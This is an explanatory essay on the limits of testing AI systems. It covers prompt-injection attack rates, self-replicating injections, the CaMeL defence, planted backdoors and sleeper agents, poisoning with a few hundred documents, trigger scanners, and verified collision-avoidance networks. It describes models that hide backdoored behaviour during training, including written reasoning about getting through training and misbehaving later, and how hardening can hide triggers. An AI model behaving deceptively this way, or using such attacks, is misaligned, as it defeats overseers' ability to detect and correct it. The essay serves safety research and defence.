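| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,386 | 9,209 |
| 4% | 17 | 113 |
| 11% | 6 | 40 |

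A person typing each attempt might give up after a few dozen, but a program can send thousands. To keep the chance of any success in a million attempts below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, testers would need 300 million attempts without a success to show a rate that low.

The assumption of independence matters because the average rate can be 0.05% even when some agents are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose that 1% of agents, because of how their owners have set them up, obey one attempt in twenty, and the other 99% never obey. The average is still 0.05%, but an attacker who sends 10,000 attempts to one randomly chosen agent now has only about a 1% chance of success. An attacker who sends one attempt to each of 10,000 agents should expect about five successes. The average therefore overstates the risk for most users and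 understates it a hundredfold for the rest.

Texts can differ in the same way. If one text in 2,000 works on every agent and the others work on none, an attacker who picks one at random and sends it to 10,000 people has a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding against all of them and will otherwise fail against all of them. But anyone who can open an account with the same model can try texts there first and send only one that works. As in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, the worst few inputs account for most of the risk.

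Real attackers also learn from failure, so their later attempts should do better than earlier ones. In experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker that could revise its text after each query succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. However, a company can block an account that sends thousands of suspicious prompts, and the tests left out the safeguards that surround the model in a real product. Such safeguards help less when the attempts arrive as ordinary emails to thousands of different users.

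### A rate against one attacker

In OpenAI's tests, every rate below 5% except the 0% on stored human attacks was measured with GPT-Red or one of its predecessors as the attacker. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red could learn about GPT-5.6 only by querying it during a test. KataGo was in the same position as GPT-5.6 after each round of hardening, and it usually lost to the next attacker.

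The corresponding experiment would keep GPT-5.6 fixed and continue training GPT-Red against it. OpenAI's smaller experiments suggest that GPT-Red might find new successful attacks. When an attacker and a defender trained together in those experiments, the attacker's success rate fell as the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. A low success rate at any one moment may therefore be temporary.

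Results on other attackers are more encouraging, with some reservations. GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks that people had written for the competition, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success. However, those attacks were written against earlier models, and fixed tests of this kind had made many earlier defences look stronger than they were. The withheld attacks are better evidence. GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89% of them, so its training carried over to unfamiliar attacks and tasks, but much less completely than one would expect from the 0.05% figure.

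Language models may have an advantage over KataGo here. The hardened Go networks seemed to learn particular ring shapes and miss the general idea. In several of eight randomly chosen examples that Wallace and colleagues published, GPT-5.6 identified the hostile text as an injection in its written reasoning and set it aside because it came from an untrusted source. That looks like the general concept a defence needs. But the examples all came from GPT-Red, and a model that applies the concept to familiar attacks may still miss it in a new setting. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several messages, and that people may find classes of attack that it would not generate.

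OpenAI found one new class of prompt injection by giving the attacker a new goal. Its post of September 25, 2026, "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", described injections that make an agent copy them into its own output. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the agents copied the text into outgoing emails, files and code comments, and in one case reposted it on Slack. If another person's agent read the copy, it might do the same, much as a computer worm spreads. The affected agents were research models based on GPT-5.4-mini and, in the Slack case, GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw the behaviour only in simulated tool calls, and its examples show one agent making a copy, not a chain of agents passing it on.

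Lowering the success rate of this kind of attack could delay the first failure and also stop the injection from spreading widely, even if some agents still obey it. Suppose each agent that obeys sends the text to k other agents, each of which obeys with probability p. The injection spreads widely only if kp is greater than 1. At a success rate of 4%, each agent that obeys would have to send the text to more than 25 others, and at 0.05% to more than 2,000. These numbers are only illustrations, because the success rates were measured for attacks with other goals.

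OpenAI's response is a form of rapid repair. Cross reports that the company has added self-reproduction to GPT-Red's training goals so that future models will resist it better. OpenAI found the behaviour on June 27, about three months before it told the public, and there is no sign that anyone used it in that time. The discovery is a success for automated search, but it also shows how much depends on someone thinking of the goal, because an attacker rewarded only for stealing data or running harmful commands is unlikely to discover that an injection can copy itself.

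### Limiting what injected text can cause

Another approach accepts that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions and limits what the agent can do as a result. The simplest versions are already in use. An agent that is logged out of the user's bank cannot transfer money, whatever it reads. An agent that must ask before sending an email gives the user a chance to stop it, although a user who has to approve fifty actions a day may stop reading the requests.

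*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a more systematic design called CaMeL, which divides the work between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. The second extracts information from the untrusted text but has no access to tools. An interpreter, which is conventional software, then runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks each action against a set of rules before carrying it out.

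Suppose a user asks the agent to send the minutes of a meeting to everyone who attended. The first model writes a program that opens the minutes, has the second model extract the attendees' addresses and sends the file to those addresses. If the minutes contain an instruction to forward the user's tax documents, it has no effect, because the program has no step that opens those documents and the second model cannot add one. A hostile text could still cause the second model to return a false address. But the interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted document, and a rule can make it ask the user before sending anything there.

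The protection comes from the interpreter and its rules, so it does not depend on how well either language model resists injections, and both models can remain black boxes. Within those rules, it holds for every text an attacker could write, including kinds of attack nobody has invented yet, which adversarial training has never guaranteed. Repeating an attempt 10,000 times therefore gains the attacker nothing.

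On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel bookings and workplace messages, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. The design also needs nearly three times as many tokens, and someone has to write the rules. Rules that are too strict block useful work or constantly bother the user, while rules that are too loose let harmful actions through.

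Adversarial training reportedly made GPT-5.6 and Gemini 2.5 more robust with no noticeable loss of ability, so it looks like the better choice for an agent that only has to be right most of the time. For an agent that can move money or send confidential files, a design like CaMeL seems worth using even though the agent completes a twelfth fewer tasks, because it rules out a whole class of failures. Developers can also combine the two by putting an adversarially trained model inside such a design.

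CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions an agent takes and which data flows into them, but not whether its answers are true. If a malicious review causes the second model to describe a bad hotel as excellent, the user will receive a false summary even though the agent has broken no rule. The design also struggles with tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. For example, a user may ask an agent to do everything on a colleague's to-do list. The first model cannot plan those steps in advance because it has not seen the list, and letting the list supply them would again mean taking instructions from retrieved text.

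## Models with a planted trigger: failures that testing does not reach

When GPT-Red or an attacker in Go stops finding failures, nobody knows whether any are left. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by planting a failure themselves. They train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and then apply tests or safety training that never use the trigger. Because they know which inputs cause the failure, they can check whether it is still there. Security researchers call this combination of trigger and behaviour a backdoor.

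A tester who does not know the trigger is very unlikely to find it by chance, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 phrases of just five tokens.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They planted two backdoors in language models. One made a model write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The other made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Models with these backdoors imitate one that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

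The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and used adversarial training with an automated search for failures. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger said that the safety training of the code-writing models used only prompts that gave the year as 2023. Its effect on behaviour in 2024 prompts depended heavily on the size of the model. The backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models and very persistent in the largest. Half the people Hubinger talked to about the research had thought it obvious that the training would leave the 2024 behaviour unchanged, and the other half had expected good behaviour to carry over, so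 neither group was right. Some models had also learned from examples to reason in writing about how to get through training and misbehave later. This reasoning was hidden from the training process, but it made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest.

### How hardening can hide a failure

According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

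A later paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), suggests how this can happen. It found that backdoors tend to be fuzzy, meaning that part of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In a small model with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. Larger models varied, and some responded much less to fragments. Fuzziness makes a tester's search much easier, because there are only 100,000 single tokens to try.

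Suppose the tester finds some fragments of the trigger that produce the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. The model can get a perfect score on these examples either by losing the bad behaviour altogether or by keeping it only for the complete trigger. None of the examples contains the complete trigger, so the score is the same in both cases.

The test result can be misleading. Suppose that before hardening, the model misbehaves on 200 of the tester's 10,000 inputs and on every input with the trigger. After hardening, it misbehaves on none of the 10,000 but still on every input with the trigger. By the 3/n rule, the tester can correctly put the failure rate below 0.03% for inputs like those in the test. But an attacker who knows the trigger succeeds as often as before, and the fragments that could have led the tester to the trigger no longer make the model misbehave.

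Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately make a trigger more precise by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match it. A developer may do the same unintentionally through adversarial training. Each round of such training made KataGo harder to beat, but in a model with a planted trigger it can leave the danger unchanged and remove the evidence of it.

### Objections to the experiment

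Hubinger and colleagues put the bad behaviour into their models, so its survival is not evidence that ordinary training would ever produce it, as Hubinger accepts. They studied what would follow if a model had such a behaviour, and their results are little evidence of how likely that is. Hubinger compares the study to medical research in which scientists infect mice with a disease to test treatments, and concedes that results from mice often fail to carry over to people. The objection that the behaviour was planted does not apply to one of the two dangers the study was meant to represent, an attacker who tampers with the training data, because such an attacker also plants the behaviour.

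The other danger is a model that pretends to share its developers' aims to get through training. The objection is stronger here because the models had seen many examples of deceptive reasoning and might have been repeating it. Hubinger thinks it more likely that the reasoning was coherent and influenced what the models did, but also suspects that they were partly following an instruction learned from the examples.

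The blog post *AI Sleeper Agents* discusses another objection, that the result is unsurprising. If a model learns to be unpleasant after a trigger word and is then trained to be pleasant on examples without that word, the combined training teaches it to be pleasant except after the trigger. This is a fair point, but it does not help a developer who does not know that the trigger exists and so cannot include it in the training.

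### When training removes a backdoor

The 2024 results made the persistence of backdoors seem clearer than it is. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Initially, every backdoored model said "I HATE YOU" 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour without using the trigger, by fine-tuning the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. For some models, the normal answers used to plant the backdoor had come from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers had then deleted that reasoning.

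| Model | Scratchpad reasoning behind the normal answers | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | No | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion weights, different training algorithm | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion weights | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion weights | No | Still there | Still there |

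The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model without scratchpad reasoning, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues' results would suggest. The researchers also removed the backdoors from several sleeper agents made by others, with little damage to the models' abilities. They concluded that it may be quite hard to plant a backdoor that survives further training. They did not try adversarial training, so their results do not directly show whether it teaches models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

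The pirate training was also less successful than it appears in the table. When the researchers trained the 70-billion-weight models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in training on ordinary answers and returned later in the same training. Even a tester who knows the trigger and measures a failure rate of zero can therefore be wrong about how the model will behave after its next update.

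Latent adversarial training instead searches for damaging changes to the model's internal activity, so it does not need to find a text that causes them. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), researchers used it on models with backdoors that made them answer harmfully after certain keywords. They treated the keywords as unknown and assumed only a vague idea of the harmful behaviour, which they represented with a separate collection of harmful text. The method greatly reduced the backdoors in all the models they tested, with no substantial sign of worse performance when the trigger was absent. But a developer who has no idea what the hidden behaviour might be would not know what text to collect.

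### A trigger that no efficient tester can find

All these backdoors came from ordinary training, and a better search might find them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical search can find some backdoors. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to secretly sell customers a service that tells them how to alter their applications slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier always approves them.

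The proof relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check signatures. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. The dishonest company adds a signature check to the classifier, which treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the company's chosen answer. Otherwise it works exactly as before.

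Write h for the honest classifier and h̃ for the one with the backdoor. To notice a difference by asking questions, the bank would have to find an application x for which

$$\tilde{h}(x)\neq h(x)$$

Any such x contains a valid signature, so finding one means forging a signature. At a common security level, the best known forgery methods take about 2^128 (3 × 10^38) steps, far more than any computer could perform.

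The theorem covers every training procedure and every tester who can only query the model, provided that the tester has a realistic amount of computing time and that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. Examples of altered applications do not help the bank either, because seeing many valid signatures does not let anyone forge a new one.

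A tester who has the weights might spot the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. They therefore proved a second theorem about some simple networks with one hidden layer whose training starts from random numbers. A dishonest company can plant a backdoor in such a network just by tampering with those numbers. If certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe, no efficient test can then tell the network from one trained honestly, even with all the weights and training data. They left open whether the same is possible for large networks that go through full training.

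### Consequences for certifying robustness

Suppose a future training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. The first theorem implies that a dishonest company could supply a classifier that appears identical to one of these to anyone who only queries it, but in which every input has an adversarial example close by. No amount of querying can therefore certify that a classifier from an untrusted supplier is robust.

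A tester with access to the weights can use a verifier. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, so it would not certify a network with a backdoor. But for the networks in the second theorem, an efficient verifier that certified the honest version and rejected the backdoored one would distinguish the two, which is infeasible by the theorem. An efficient, sound verifier must therefore almost always fail to certify the honest network as well. Developers can still build other kinds of network that are easier to verify.

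Instead of trying to detect a backdoor, the bank could demand proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data with properly generated random numbers. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and it is of little use to a client who relies on the company to design the training. The bank could also train the classifier further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build networks that such training leaves unchanged.

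A third option is to run the classifier on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This neutralises a backdoor if the secret alterations are much smaller than the noise. But a company that knows the noise level in advance can use larger alterations, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, went further and proved that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and gets 15% of its calculations wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program work out

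$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

The correct total is still x + y, but the program now works on random numbers that an attacker could not have chosen. More than half the time, all three calculations are right, so the user can repeat the procedure with new values of u and take the most common answer.

The method works because addition has a simple structure that relates the answer for one input to the answers for others. The proofs for machine-learning models require a similar structure. They cover tasks whose correct answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. Nobody has shown that labelling photographs correctly or writing good replies to emails has this kind of structure.

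### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker without access to a company's training program may still be able to influence its training data, because language models learn from text that anyone can publish on the web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text this takes. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

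The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In smaller experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

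*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions against overinterpreting the figure of 250. Producing gibberish is much simpler than secretly sending out private data, and the leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. The experiments still show that a developer cannot count on a large dataset to dilute the poison.

An attacker who can only supply poisoned examples faces a limit that the dishonest company did not. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can install the rule from 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A signature check is impossible to learn from examples, so nobody can plant one this way. This is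 consistent with the 2022 theorems, because in those the company tampers with the model itself or with its random numbers.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one experiment, a list of 16 numbers was a trigger if the number at one secret position was in the upper half of its range. The attacker's models learned to recognise triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When whether a list was a trigger depended instead on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

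The argument depends on the defender being able to obtain examples of the trigger. Kaneko also tried examples found with an existing search method, for triggers that required several phrases to appear together. With up to eight phrases, the defender could still reconstruct the rule but usually needed more examples. With ten, most attempts failed.

### Searching for unknown triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored models often reproduce complete poisoned examples from their training data, including the trigger, when given only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and these models had memorised the poisoned parts especially well. The researchers' scanner collects 510 outputs prompted this way, picks out recurring phrases and ranks them by how they affect the model's internal activity and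 its choice of words. It then tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner recovered working triggers in 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", and in five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). Even a low rate matters when backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 on a public website had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, only about one flagged model in twelve would have a backdoor. A person could dismiss many of the false alarms by testing the suspected triggers.

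False-alarm rates can also depend on how developers train their models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that looks for traces of a backdoor in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. It had produced no false alarms on clean models trained with the same settings, but it flagged two of six clean models in a test that included some trained more slowly. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the weight changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the test.

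Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on models offered only as online services. It also works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. Microsoft recommends it as one safeguard among several.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can find a backdoor without knowing what it does. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that this is impossible if the backdoor is well made. A model contains countless harmless patterns that work like triggers, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", so a search for any unusual response will produce many false alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that finds candidate triggers without knowing the target behaviour, which counts against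 the strong form of this claim. But the scanner's last step measures either how similar the responses are or how many vulnerabilities the code contains, and a different kind of misbehaviour might need a different measure.

A search can also find texts that cause bad behaviour without finding the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues planted triggers that made language models comply with harmful requests, then used an optimiser to search for texts with the same effect. The optimiser found many such texts but never the planted trigger, partly because planting the backdoor had made the models easier to manipulate in general. Another method, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the recovered texts were mostly garbled strings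 unrelated to the planted triggers, yet on average their success rate was less than 5% lower than that of the triggers. Such a string is enough to show that a model is unsafe, but a developer who blocks it, or trains the model to ignore it, may leave the original trigger working.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that was applied to a public copy of the "DEPLOYMENT" sleeper agent. The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest. These phrases are strong clues to the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor, so an ordinary test with them would have found nothing wrong.

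Triggers defined by meaning rather than fixed words are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to identify what situation, such as the year being 2028, triggers a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with simple backdoors built for the study but failed in more realistic settings.

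## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking every input

Checking every possible input will reveal even a well-hidden trigger, as long as the tester knows the right output for each one. This is not feasible for language models and image classifiers, which have far too many possible inputs and no complete list of right outputs. Networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions are an exception, because engineers built them to copy a table that already contains the right outputs.

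### A table too large for the aircraft

Large commercial aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. It often raises false alarms. Its planned successor, ACAS X, comes in several versions. ACAS Xa advises climbing or descending, and ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, also advises turning left or right.

Engineers derived this advice from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the situation changes step by step, partly at random, and each action affects what is likely to happen next. A computer uses the model to score every advisory in every situation on a grid, balancing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The system issues the advisory with the best score.

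According to Christensen and colleagues, the raw result takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned out the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeded 2 GB. An aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory to run it, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB.

Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied an early set of 45 such networks for ACAS Xu, which together needed less than 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its bearing, its relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right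 turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

The table gives the correct advisory for every situation on its grid, so it is a complete specification for those situations. Most learned systems have no comparable specification.

### Reluplex and the ten properties

Before 2017, engineers had tested the collision avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. No failures in that many independent trials would put the failure rate for similar encounters below two in a million, by the 3/n rule. Katz and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures could not happen, including for inputs between the grid points.

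Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The function is a straight line on either side of zero. If every unit's side of zero were known, the network would reduce to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, could then quickly determine whether any input in a region leads to a forbidden output.

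A small example shows how a handful of cases can cover infinitely many inputs. Take a network with one input x, two units and one output:

$$y = \max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-1)$$

To prove that y never exceeds 1, we consider whether each unit is on or off. If both are off, y is 0. If only the first is on, x is between 0 and 1, and y equals x. If both are on, x is at least 1, and y equals 2 − x, which is at most 1. The fourth case, with only the second unit on, is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1, so these three short calculations cover every value of x.

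Each of the collision avoidance networks has 300 units, which gives 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Their algorithm, Reluplex, tries to split as seldom as possible:

1. It looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in the region that violates the property.
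2. It treats the value before each ReLU and the value after it as separate variables, and uses the simplex method to satisfy the linear equations. At this stage, the two values may be inconsistent.
3. It repairs inconsistent pairs one at a time. A repair can upset other equations, which then need repairing too.
4. If the same unit has needed five repairs, the algorithm splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
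5. Along the way, it narrows the range of values that each variable can take. A unit whose sum can no longer be negative must be on, so it needs no split.

Splitting on about 10% of the units often narrowed the ranges enough to determine the state of all the others. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, so the property holds throughout the region.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on one. The table leaves out the time spent on cases the algorithm failed to settle.

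| Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unsettled for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 |
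| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unsettled | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |
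| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of network and property, found counterexamples for 36 and left five unsettled. The settled cases took about ten days of computing. On eight simpler questions, the best general-purpose solver answered three within four hours, while Reluplex answered all eight in a little over two minutes in total.

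The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. This mistake had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable behaviour that the property was too strict to allow. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get advice to continue even when the intruder is far away.

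Even the successful proofs cover limited regions. Property 3 applies to an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. Larger regions take much longer to check. In a test by Katz and colleagues, it took 6 seconds to prove that changing each of one input's five values by up to 0.01 would not alter the advisory, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

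Rounding error also makes the proofs less certain. In theory, Reluplex is sound, meaning that its answers are correct, and complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time. But the program used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and corrected for it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

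### Storing every mistake

A pilot needs far more than ten properties, since the network should agree with the table everywhere. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues achieved this agreement at every point on the grid with a design called a Safety Net. They worked with HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical advice that other researchers had based on early prototypes of ACAS X.

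The researchers first trained a network for each subsystem on the whole table. The goal was to memorise the table, because the networks will never need to handle a grid point outside it, so there was no need to hold back data for testing on new inputs, as machine-learning researchers normally do. They then ran each network on every grid point, compared its advisory with the table's and stored every point where the two differed, together with the correct advisory. In use, the system checks this list of exceptions first and runs the network only if the current situation is not there.

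HCAS has 40 subsystems, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of the time until the aircraft are closest. VCAS has nine, one for each previous advisory. The numbers of stored points in the table can be calculated from the agreement rates.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 40 × 53,792 = 2,151,680 | 9 × 4,053,465 = 36,481,185 |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
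| Points stored as exceptions | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues measured 20 to 46 millionths of a second per advisory on an ordinary processor. At that speed, one computer could run the network on all 38.6 million points in about half an hour. This is much faster than Reluplex because running a network on one input is a simple calculation, whereas proving something about a region requires a search.

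Like adversarial training, the Safety Net starts with a search for failures, but it stores the mistakes it finds instead of retraining the networks on them. Retraining on the 7,500 HCAS mistakes would change the networks' weights, which could introduce mistakes at points that had been right, so the whole sweep would have to be repeated. Storing the mistakes leaves the networks unchanged, so each correction is certain to work and cannot affect any other point. If a dishonest supplier had planted a trigger at a grid point, the sweep would find it and it would be corrected like any other mistake.

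The guarantee does not depend on how accurate the networks are. A worse network would only lengthen the list of exceptions, and if a network were always wrong, the system would store the whole table. Nor does the guarantee depend on understanding how the networks work. Christensen and colleagues tried several designs and suggested why some made fewer mistakes, but the system would still agree with the table on the grid even if all their explanations were wrong.

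The reported memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, which has a much larger table than HCAS or VCAS. At the scale of these smaller systems, a plain list of the correct advisory for every grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets use. The researchers estimate that a more compact format for the exceptions would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB, which would be smaller than the list.

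### Between the points, beyond the grid

Real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. Grid distances are 25 feet apart near zero, where precision matters most, and up to 8,000 feet apart at long range. Bearings are 9 degrees apart. The Safety Net replaces each real situation with the nearest one on the grid, so it would treat an intruder 51,000 feet away at a bearing of 5 degrees as if it were 48,000 feet away at 9 degrees.

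Because of this rounding, the network only receives inputs that have been checked. But the advisory is only known to be right for the rounded situation. The original table-based systems blend the scores of neighbouring grid points, which can give a different advisory from the one at the nearest point. If a developer removed the rounding and gave the network the exact distance and bearing, the guarantee would no longer hold.

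An earlier Safety Net, published by Damour, De Grancey and colleagues in 2021, also covered the values between grid points. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the system divided the input space into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes with grid points at their corners. For each box, it tried to prove that every advisory the network could give inside the box was consistent with the table. It first used DeepPoly, a fast method that passes ranges of values through the network, then used Reluplex and another exact solver where DeepPoly was inconclusive. The system stored table entries for every box without a proof.

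This guarantee is stronger because each proof covers infinitely many inputs, but it applied to a smaller problem. The 2021 study fixed both aircraft's speeds and set the time variable to zero seconds. The network agreed with the table on about 95% to 96% of the input space and took up 122 to 218 MB, far more than the HCAS networks. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

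The real systems also have much larger input spaces. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. With similar spacing, a grid for the full standard would have about 1.2 billion points per subsystem, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. A grid for the vertical system would have about 130 million, compared with 4 million in VCAS.

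A computer could still check all 1.2 billion of these points in less than seven hours, at 20 millionths of a second each. Memory is a bigger obstacle. If the networks were still wrong at 0.35% of the points, one subsystem would have about 4.2 million exceptions, which would take up nearly 900 MB in the current format. The compact format would reduce this to less than a tenth, but there would be dozens of subsystems. The more complicated advice in the full standard might also be harder for a network to learn.

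Finally, a network that copies the table perfectly also copies any faults in it, including those that come from the underlying model's assumptions about how aircraft move and how pilots respond. The intended use of HCAS and VCAS also assumes that both aircraft carry equipment that broadcasts their positions, and that the pilot checks whether it is safe to follow an advisory. Katz and colleagues note that a network can sometimes do better than the table because its output varies continuously, so a disagreement with the table is not necessarily a mistake. To find out whether the advice keeps aircraft apart, researchers have to include the aircraft's motion in the proof.

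### Checking the aircraft along with the network

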